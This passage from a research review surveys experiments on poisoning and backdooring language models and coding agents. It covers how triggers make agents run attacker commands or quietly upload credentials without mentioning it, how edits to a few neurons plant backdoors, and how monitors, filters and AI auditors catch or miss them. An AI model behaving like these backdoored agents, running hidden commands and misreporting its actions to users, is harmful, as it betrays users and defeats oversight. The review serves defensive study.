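By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate when the dataset has 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. The fit is rough (it predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, below the measured range), and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch changes the weights, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Passing 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

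A larger set of experiments led to the same conclusion but found a different threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the backdoor was a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when they made up nearly half of the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden, and when there were at least as many of them as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made the hidden tool call on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

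In some settings, clean data strengthens a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts with that first name and on none with other names. Training for longer on the poisoned lists didn't have this effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

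Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits in a small equation. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is

$$y = a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{trigger}$$

where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a number list and "trigger" is 1 if it contains the name. Every poisoned example has both, so the poisoned data only shows that $a + b$ is large. Training then tends to credit the task, which has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. Clean number lists without the name show that $a$ is close to zero, so $b$ must be large. The clean data has taught the model what the trigger is.

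Testing data batch by batch can therefore miss a backdoor. A company could fine-tune a test model on a suspicious supplier's records alone and find nothing wrong, then mix the same records into its main dataset and get a working backdoor. Clarke and colleagues still found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary, however much clean data they added. The effect also depends on the clean examples resembling the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it.

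### A backdoor that runs commands

An agent, meaning a model connected to tools, can do more damage than a model that only prints gibberish. Most agents go through several further stages of training between pretraining and release. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining could persist through those stages and make an agent run an attacker's command.

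The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of this text, or 100 million tokens. The attacker's command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same command allows many different attacks.

The models then went through three stages of training on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples taught them to follow instructions and use a command line. Preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers taught them to favour safe responses. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving 200 command-line tasks. The resulting agents turn a user's request into a shell command.

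Hu and colleagues compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths appear on that company's machines in normal use, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after the model's release.

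Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were imitation chat transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical texts that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Declarations worked much better. With the ordinary trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7% of the time using declarations, against 3.2% using demonstrations. They think that training on clean chats easily overwrites an imitated pattern but leaves a learned "fact" intact.

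The table gives the results for declarations after all later training. "One attempt" is the average success rate per attempt. "Any of 32" is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. The range covers three training runs.

| Parameters | Trigger | One attempt | Any of 32 | Range for any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
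| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The 32-attempt results are more relevant to an attacker who wants to get into any machine at a large company, because that attacker gets many attempts and needs only one success. For an attack on a single user on a single occasion, the one-attempt column is more relevant. The successes with the rare trigger were concentrated on certain prompts. In 32 tries, 10.5% of prompts produced the command at least once, but roughly 40% would have if every prompt had carried the same risk per attempt.

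The experimenters counted the commands in the generated text but did not run them. A separate language model classified 98.5% of the commands in the ordinary-trigger tests, and 93.7% in the rare-trigger tests, as likely to work as written.

The controls are strong evidence that the poison caused the behaviour. Models that went through identical training without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After later training, poisoned models never produced it in response to a standard set of 300 command-line requests. They produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-trigger test prompts with the trigger removed. An ordinary capability test would not have raised suspicion. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. After all later training, the poisoned models chose the right command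 name in 67.2% of cases, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They gave exactly the right command in 11.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

Hu and colleagues tested the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed, but they report no matching control for the ordinary trigger, in which the same requests would mention a neutral path. The ordinary-trigger requests asked the agent to set up machines, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. For the rare trigger, they excluded requests to download or install anything. So 92.7% and 10.5% come from different kinds of task, and some of the gap may have nothing to do with the trigger. The poisoned models may also have learned to answer set-up requests more generally with the attacker's command. The clean results on the standard requests are evidence against a very broad tendency to do this, but they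 don't rule out a narrower one.

### Why 250 documents were enough in only one of the experiments

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, including 250 poisoned documents. With 250, no attack succeeded after later training at any of the three model sizes. The table compares the doses for the largest models.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | Gibberish after the trigger, in all runs |
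| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare trigger | about 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% in 32 attempts |

The 20.0% in the last row comes from a single training run, because the smaller doses had only one run each. It was the best of three runs, which averaged 10.5%. Documents in the agent experiment were short (about 200 tokens), so comparing numbers of documents is slightly misleading. The closest match by amount of poisoned text is the dose of 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, which contained slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used. At that dose, the attack worked on 14 prompts in 1,000.

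This doesn't contradict the finding about counts, which concerns how one particular backdoor responds when the amount of clean data changes, not how many documents another backdoor needs. The main runs of Hu and colleagues can't test that finding, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so neither the count nor the rate varied. Some of their extra runs come closer, with 50,000 poisoned documents in datasets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens for the three model sizes. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, a pattern that no simple rule about count, rate or model size produces. The 20.8% is higher than the success rate in any of the three runs of the same model with ten times as much poison. Each of the extra settings was run only once, so luck could account for much of this.

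The implanted behaviour probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. To produce gibberish, a model only has to abandon its normal predictions, and almost any random token will do. The agent has to reproduce one specific command, including the attacker's address, in response to a request in a format that the poisoned documents never used. The results of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* fit this explanation. Its gibberish backdoor survived later training even at a poison rate of 0.001%, according to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), while its backdoors for getting round safety training mostly did not, according to Souly and colleagues.

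The effect of later training on backdoors is harder to assess. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining, before any later training could erase the backdoor. In the agent experiment, later training at first made the backdoor stronger. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger averaged 30.2% in 32 attempts, with individual runs between 1.3% and 85.0%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, presumably because it taught the models the format they needed to act on what they had learned. The next two stages changed little.

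Separating the two explanations would require putting both backdoors through both training programmes with the same number of poisoned tokens, which neither team did. Hu and colleagues cite the earlier paper as showing that such backdoors survive later training, but that paper reports that its own backdoors did not.

### Further clean training as a defence

Souly and colleagues tested several kinds of clean training, with mixed results. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

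Fine-tuning the backdoored models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, weakened the backdoors much faster. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 backdoor to below 30%, and 2,000 cut that of the Pythia backdoor nearly to zero. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well, unless the backdoor undermines something that safety training already covers, such as refusing harmful requests.

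The backdoor survived the agents' later training, even though that training was much longer. The later training taught the models to write useful commands but never paired a trigger with a safe response, so nothing in it contradicted the planted rule. The amount of clean data a developer adds may therefore matter less than whether any of it contradicts that rule.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text promoting one company over a competitor, then measured how often each model preferred the promoted company. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the poison raised this figure by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean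 fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the effect remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that backdoors were more successful in larger models after later training. The experiments differ in ways that could matter. A mild preference for a brand has no trigger, so clean conversations on similar subjects may weaken it, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. The model sizes also barely overlap. For now, either trend could be used to support a prediction about much larger models.

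### Filtering, deduplication and rewriting

Developers already filter web text for quality, and these filters might catch poison by accident. Graf and colleagues tested this by inserting poisoned comments into copies of real web pages and running the pages through the open software that produced the training dataset Dolma 3. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the pages that remained, so 5.5% of the original pages survived all three steps.

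However, the filters did not appear to be detecting the poison, because pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters assess whole pages, and most pages failed for reasons unrelated to the inserted comment. An attacker could make up for the losses by posting on about 18 times as many pages. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, did not affect survival in this test because it compared whole documents, and two different pages with the same comment are still different documents.

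Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, gibberish, the kind of poison that Souly and colleagues used, survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents. For poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most of the documents would be useless for a backdoor. False claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3%. The declarations in the agent experiment are also fluent prose, although they contain an exact command that a rewrite might garble. Hu and colleagues argue that declarations would be hard to filter, but they did not test filtering, deduplication or rewriting.

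A filter can also look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of judging one document at a time. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for image-caption pairs, on the principle that poisoned examples have to push training in a common direction and so should share detectable features. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations without knowing the poison rate, and kept more of the clean data than some competing methods. It still removed some good examples from datasets with no poison, and an attacker who knows the method might be able to design around it. Image-caption pairs also differ from web text, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the method would catch declarations.

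Examining the trained model is the last chance to catch a backdoor before release. Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to reconstruct triggers without knowing them in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, it identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Another method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found phrases close to the trigger of a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters, but none of them activated the backdoor. The agent backdoor also has a fixed output, so such tools are worth trying on it, but Hu and colleagues did not test any.

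### From the laboratory to a real developer's dataset

These experiments are good at establishing cause and effect because the experimenters know which documents are poisoned, can train the same model without them, and can vary one thing at a time. When models produce gibberish in every run with 250 poisoned documents and in no run with 100, or when a clean model never writes the attacker's command, another explanation is unlikely. Investigators of real incidents can rarely make this comparison because they don't have a copy of the affected model trained without the suspicious data.

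The experimenters have this control because they put the poison into the dataset themselves, which an outsider could not do. Hu and colleagues assume that the documents get in and land at random positions. An outsider would first have to publish them where a developer's crawler finds them, then get them past filters that the developer may keep secret. Graf and colleagues measured survival rates using one public set of filters, and a large company's filters could be stricter or just different. Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty, more than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could just make the page longer. This is a reasonable point, but getting 250 documents into a dataset is still much easier than getting in several hundred thousand.

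These pretraining experiments were also small. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while the open text collection Dolma alone contains three trillion. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because their attack's success rate was still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters. This is a plausible guess from three model sizes, but the brand-preference results suggest the opposite. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues left this stage out and don't know whether it would weaken their backdoor.

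## Experiments that hide backdoors in fine-tuned and edited models

An attacker can publish a finished model that contains a backdoor, which avoids having to get documents past a developer's filters. Anyone who downloads the model, as the messaging company does for its fraud filter, also gets the backdoor. Other attackers could offer the company a fine-tuning dataset, or tamper with the websites and tools that a developer uses to collect training examples. Most recent experiments on these attacks use agents.

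### Three ways to reach an agent's training

Developers often train agents by recording each step a strong "teacher" model takes to complete tasks, then training a smaller model on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked this process at three points. Their agents either handled customer-service requests for a simulated shop and airline or carried out tasks on simulated websites. The planted behaviour was always to send the user's private data to an outside server.

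An attacker posing as a data supplier can mix poisoned recordings into the dataset. A model publisher can release a backdoored base model, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean recordings. In what Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output, without touching the dataset or the model. The teacher model follows these instructions while the developer records it, and the smaller model learns to follow them too.

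| Entry point | Task | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning dataset | Customer service | 40 (1%) | 0% |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Customer service | 80 (2%) | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Customer service | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Websites | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Base model, before clean fine-tuning | Customer service | 50% | Above 90% |
| Base model, before clean fine-tuning | Websites | 25% | 100% |
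| Environment | Customer service | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Environment | Websites | 1,242 (2.3%) | About 92% |

With a poisoned dataset, the customer-service backdoor almost never worked at 80 examples and almost always worked at 100. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data. Larger models were no safer. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

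The backdoors in the base models survived training on thousands of clean examples. On the website tasks, the clean data even came from the same collection as the poisoned data, with the poisoned examples removed. This fits the earlier finding that training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor unless the data contradicts the planted behaviour.

In the environment-poisoning experiments, Boisvert and colleagues tested the smaller models with the same planted instructions that the teacher had read. Untrained models already obeyed these instructions 17% of the time in customer service and 41% of the time on websites. Poisoning raised the rates to 100% and about 92%. The effect is large, but the agents learned to obey one openly malicious instruction, which a filter is more likely to spot than an innocent-looking trigger.

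The team also ran the poisoned datasets through four guardrail models, which are language models that flag harmful content. On the directly poisoned data, none caught more than 8% of the malicious examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service examples, because they contained addresses and card numbers. Another caught 69.3% of the malicious examples in the website data from the poisoned environment, with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the nearly 400 examples it missed would still be enough for an attack. This is less certain than they suggest, because their benchmark of 225 examples is the smallest number that gave any success and comes from a different dataset with a different trigger.

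### A backdoored model with better scores

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) acted as a publisher who fine-tunes an open model and releases the result. They used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough for people to run on their own machines. They tested the models in three coding-agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and Pi), which give a model access to files and run the commands it writes. When a file or other tool output contained the trigger, the model was meant to delete the user's working files, leak every command the user typed, or open the machine to remote control.

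The most heavily poisoned training set contained 1,200 poisoned recordings, about 2,400 ordinary ones, and 1,200 copies of the poisoned recordings without the trigger or the malicious command. A quarter of the training examples were poisoned, but Syros and colleagues call this a poison rate of 50% because they divide by the number of ordinary recordings. The attacks succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of tests on five open-source projects outside the training data. With half as many poisoned recordings, they succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4%. Syros and colleagues tested only one backdoor, which leaked commands, with 240 or fewer poisoned recordings. It never worked on these projects, but it sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data.

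Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, but they tested their agents on the same kind of task that the examples came from. Success on such tasks can make a backdoor look more reliable than it would be on other users' computers, where the tasks may differ.

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary coding. Syros and colleagues then added a short round of reinforcement learning on harmless coding tasks, which restored some of that ability without removing the backdoor. The table shows the models with the command-leaking backdoor.

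| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | n/a |
| 4 billion | After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | n/a |
| 9 billion | After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
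| 9 billion | After reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model ended up better than the original on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. The larger model stayed below the original on both, partly because it ran out of time more often. Among runs that didn't time out, the larger model also beat the original on TerminalBench-Lite, by 57.8% to 51.3%.

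People often choose among published versions of an open model by their benchmark scores, so a backdoored version that scores 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for the original, gives them a good reason to switch. Users who reran the benchmark would confirm the higher score, because its tasks don't contain the trigger. The backdoor doesn't improve the score. The backdoored version had extra reinforcement learning that the original did not, and an honest publisher who gave the original the same training without the backdoor might get an even better score. But users who have only the original and the backdoored version can't make that comparison.

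The poisoned recordings came from Claude Code, and the backdoor worked less well in Pi and Codex. It succeeded 97.0% of the time on the smaller model and 91.0% on the larger in Claude Code, compared with 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi and 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex. Syros and colleagues also trained a version to work only in Claude Code, which succeeded there 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger, and never in Pi. A model-sharing site that tests uploads in one program could therefore miss a backdoor aimed at another.

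Someone who read the models' reasoning would have a fair chance of noticing this attack, because the models write it out before they act, and the poisoned examples trained them to mention the trigger and the malicious command there. When Syros and colleagues left these remarks out of the training examples, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. They think more elaborate training might make the backdoor work without the remarks.

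### Commands that the agent never mentions

Many users check an agent's commands at first, then approve them automatically and read only its summary. The backdoor in *SilentCall* exploits this habit. *SilentCall* trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair contained a trigger in the background information and an extra call that uploaded the user's credentials. The two were otherwise identical, including the reply to the user.

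With the trigger present, every backdoored version made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of tests, and none of the replies mentioned it. An unmodified model that saw the same call in its history mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The backdoored agents also made the correct call 95% to 97% of the time, so users usually got the result they had asked for. The models learned not to mention the upload by training on replies that left it out, although no part of the training rewarded silence.

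On 18 standard benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same on average as the original, while the 4-billion-parameter ones lost about six percentage points. Benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety didn't reliably distinguish the backdoored models from models trained the same way without the poisoned data.

### Changing fewer than ten neurons

The backdoors in *Kerkoporta* and *SilentCall* each took a fine-tuning run. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted one by editing six or seven neurons. A neuron is a small unit that responds to certain patterns and adds something to the model's running calculation. The output of a layer of $N$ neurons is

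$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\, w_n$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state at that point, $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it, and $w_n$ is what the neuron adds. The last such layer of an 8-billion-parameter model contains more than 12,000 neurons, and some of them are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions.

The Lazarus attack rewrites a few dormant neurons. Each neuron's activation stays close to zero on ordinary text but rises sharply after the trigger, pushing the model towards one token of the attacker's command. The number of neurons therefore limits the length of the command but not the damage, because a short command can download a much longer program.

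Zeng and colleagues also prove that the edit can be nearly invisible in ordinary use. If switching off the chosen neurons changes the model's predictions by an average of $\kappa$ (measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), the edited model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's by an average of at most

$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon$$

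where the attacker can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired. In two of the models, $\kappa$ stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons switched off, which gives a bound of about 2.2 percentage points. The proof covers only the ordinary texts that the attacker took into account, and it assumes that the model's internal state clearly separates them from texts with the trigger.

Editing seven neurons made Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for command-line work, produce the command in 98.8% of triggered tests. The attackers needed only 23 example sessions to set the weights. With the same number of examples, the larger Qwen3.6-27B produced the command in 51.0% of triggered tests, and about 2,400 examples raised this to 83.7%. Neither model produced the command in any test without the trigger. On a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original Qwen model solved 41 and each of two edited versions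 solved 37. With one attempt per task, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The basic method involves no training, but these figures come from a refined version that trains only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps. They also measure a weaker form of success than the rates in *Kerkoporta*, where programs ran the commands. Zeng and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and checked whether the model predicted each token of a harmless test command, given the correct tokens before it. In a harder test, which required the command to be in each agent program's own format, success ranged from 26% to 75%.

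The idea came from Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues spent months developing it and alerted security teams inside and outside Microsoft before publishing. They think coding assistants make such attacks easier for people with less expertise.

### Rates of detection and false alarms

To find a backdoor, a defender can examine the commands a model issues, the text it reproduces or its weights. The table lists detectors that researchers have tested, including the scanner from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The tests used different backdoors, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

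| Method | Detected | False alarms | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command monitor (*SilentCall*) | 100% of malicious calls | 1.73% of legitimate calls | The agent's tool calls, before they run |
| Sampling at high temperature (*SilentCall*) | Malicious call in 2.1–4.1% of untriggered samples from backdoored models | None in 12,000 samples from honest models | The weights and a way to recognise the call |
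| Trigger scanner (Microsoft) | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models | The weights and tokenizer |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | 72.8% of edited models | 1.0% of clean models | The weights and up to two hours per model |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 (Zeng and colleagues) | 56.1% of edited models | 1.9% of clean models | The weights and up to two hours per model |
| Classifier using neuron measurements (Zeng and colleagues) | 91.4% of edited models | 9.7% of clean models | The weights, plus known edited and clean models to train it |
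| Comparison with base, then monitoring (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100% | 97–100% of harmless tasks | Both sets of weights and typical clean examples |
| Comparison with base and an honest twin (*SilentCall*) | More change in the backdoored model at both sizes | No rate | The base model and an honest model trained the same way |

### Watching the commands

The monitor in *SilentCall* checks an agent's tool calls before they run, so that it can stop a backdoored agent's malicious command before it does harm. A small classifier first labels each call safe, suspicious or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. For critical calls, a language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone would block 16.35% of legitimate calls. The second check reduces this to 1.73% and adds an average of about half a second per call. An agent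 that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms daily.

The monitor detected 100% of the malicious calls in the test, but they all contained the same command in different conversations, so it might do worse on other commands. In *Malice in Agentland*, OpenAI's models gave much less consistent results as judges of agents' actions. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the website tasks without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and had a false alarm rate of 89%. Sending data to another system can be legitimate, so a judge has to take the user's request and the earlier steps into account to identify when it is malicious.

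Before deploying a model, a defender can sample from it at high temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random. When sampled this way, the backdoored models in *SilentCall* sometimes made the malicious call without the trigger, while the honest models never did. The experimenters recognised the call because they had planted it. A defender would need something like the monitor's classifier to recognise an unfamiliar call, and the experimenters haven't tested high-temperature sampling with such a classifier.

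### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner searches for the backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise some of the examples that planted the backdoor, and prompting them with special tokens from their chat format can make them output fragments of these examples. The scanner collects this text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then tests whether each phrase draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output far more predictable, as triggers usually do. An approximate match is often enough, because part of the trigger also activates many backdoors.

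The scanner runs the model without training it, but it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It also can't repair models, so a company that gets a warning will usually have to discard the model, according to AI News.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would produce the same result about a quarter of the time.

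The detection rate in the table is for backdoors with fixed outputs, and those with varied outputs are harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test of the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to a broad kind of message instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Lazarus might also be difficult for this scanner, since the attack changes a few neurons and the rest of the model never learns from poisoned examples that it could later reproduce.

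Other detectors use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave, without trying to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes classifiers of this kind that, in controlled tests, ranked misbehaving cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time. They may not work on a different family of models or on a backdoor designed to avoid them.

### Asking AI agents to audit the weights

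Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit models one at a time and judge whether each had been tampered with. The auditors could inspect each model's weights and run it, but they had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit. The test set contained 114 models with Lazarus edits and 103 clean ones.

| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
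|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When either auditor reported that a model contained the edit, that was strong evidence that it did, but neither could reliably clear a model. GPT-6 Astra never declared any model clean, and 47 of the 143 models that Claude Opus 5.5 declared clean contained the edit. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. This is partly true, but a company that relied on Opus 5.5 alone would have let through about two in five edited models.

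The team then turned the auditors' methods into a simpler classifier. It checks whether any neuron in the last layer is unusual in size or direction, and runs some other checks based on the design of the attack. In the test, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, one more false alarm would have raised that rate to 12.9%.

All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the classifier was trained on models closely related to those in its test set. Its results on a different kind of edit could be much worse. Even at the measured rates, a site that received 10,000 models, 10 of them edited, would catch about 9 and wrongly flag nearly 1,000. The classifier could help the site choose which models to examine further, but the site couldn't use it to reject uploads automatically.

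### Comparing the weights with the declared base model

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). If a file is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing hashes is enough. But most people who download a modified model want the modifications, so they need a way to tell harmless changes from malicious ones.

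Comparing a model's weights with those of its declared base could plausibly reveal the Lazarus attack, which makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. Microsoft therefore advises making this comparison for every checkpoint before deployment and after each update. However, the detection rates for Lazarus come from tests without the original weights, so they don't show how much the comparison would help.

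The difference is less clear when the backdoor comes from fine-tuning. *SilentCall* compares weights using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets of weights have the same distribution of values and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. At the smaller model size, the statistic's largest value was 0.0067 for the backdoored model and 0.0030 for one trained the same way without a backdoor. At the larger size, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

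In both cases, the backdoored model had changed more than the clean one. But the larger clean model had changed over four times as much as the smaller backdoored one, so no single threshold could separate clean models from backdoored ones. The defender therefore has to train a clean model for comparison with each suspect model, using the publisher's exact recipe, which the publisher might misreport. A large model-sharing site could perhaps afford this, but few ordinary users could.

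Boisvert and colleagues tested *Watch the Weights*, a method that doesn't require a backdoor-free counterpart of the model for comparison. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags tasks that activate them unusually. It caught every attack, but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless website tasks. The method uses clean examples to establish what is normal, and those in this test were too different from the agents' real work. More representative examples might help, but a company that has just downloaded a model from an unknown source may not have any.

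In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron. They used fine-tuning to plant behaviours, including backdoors, and report that the differences between the two versions helped an auditor find what the training had added. Comparing individual neurons could therefore be more informative than a single score for the whole model. However, comparing a model with its base version will not reveal a backdoor that the base version already had, for example from poisoned web pages in its pretraining data.

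### The attacker's access

These experiments make assumptions that favour the attacker. In *Kerkoporta* and *SilentCall*, the attacker controls the entire fine-tuning process, and the attack works only if the victim chooses that model, runs it with access to valuable files and encounters the trigger. Environment poisoning requires less access, but the teacher model has to follow the planted instructions, and the resulting recordings have to pass the developer's quality checks. In the website experiment, the recordings had to pass two rounds of automated review.

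Lazarus requires write access to the stored weights. An insider might have it, and an outsider could get it by compromising an account, a development pipeline or a storage system, so models that a company trains itself are also at risk. Someone with that access could often do other damage, such as stealing data or replacing the model. A backdoor is useful to the attacker because it might remain after the company has discovered the break-in and changed its passwords.

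Microsoft published the Lazarus technique on November 10, 2026. Pogorelec reported the next day that Microsoft had not seen any attackers use it. Few companies were examining model weights for such edits at the time.

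## Experiments that recover training data from a trained model

An attacker who can read a weights file but not change it can't plant a backdoor, but may still be able to recover some of the training data. The messaging company probably guards its database of user reports, but it may be less careful with the weights, which it copies to every server that runs the filter and might share with a contractor. Weights that contain some of the reports need the same protection as the database.

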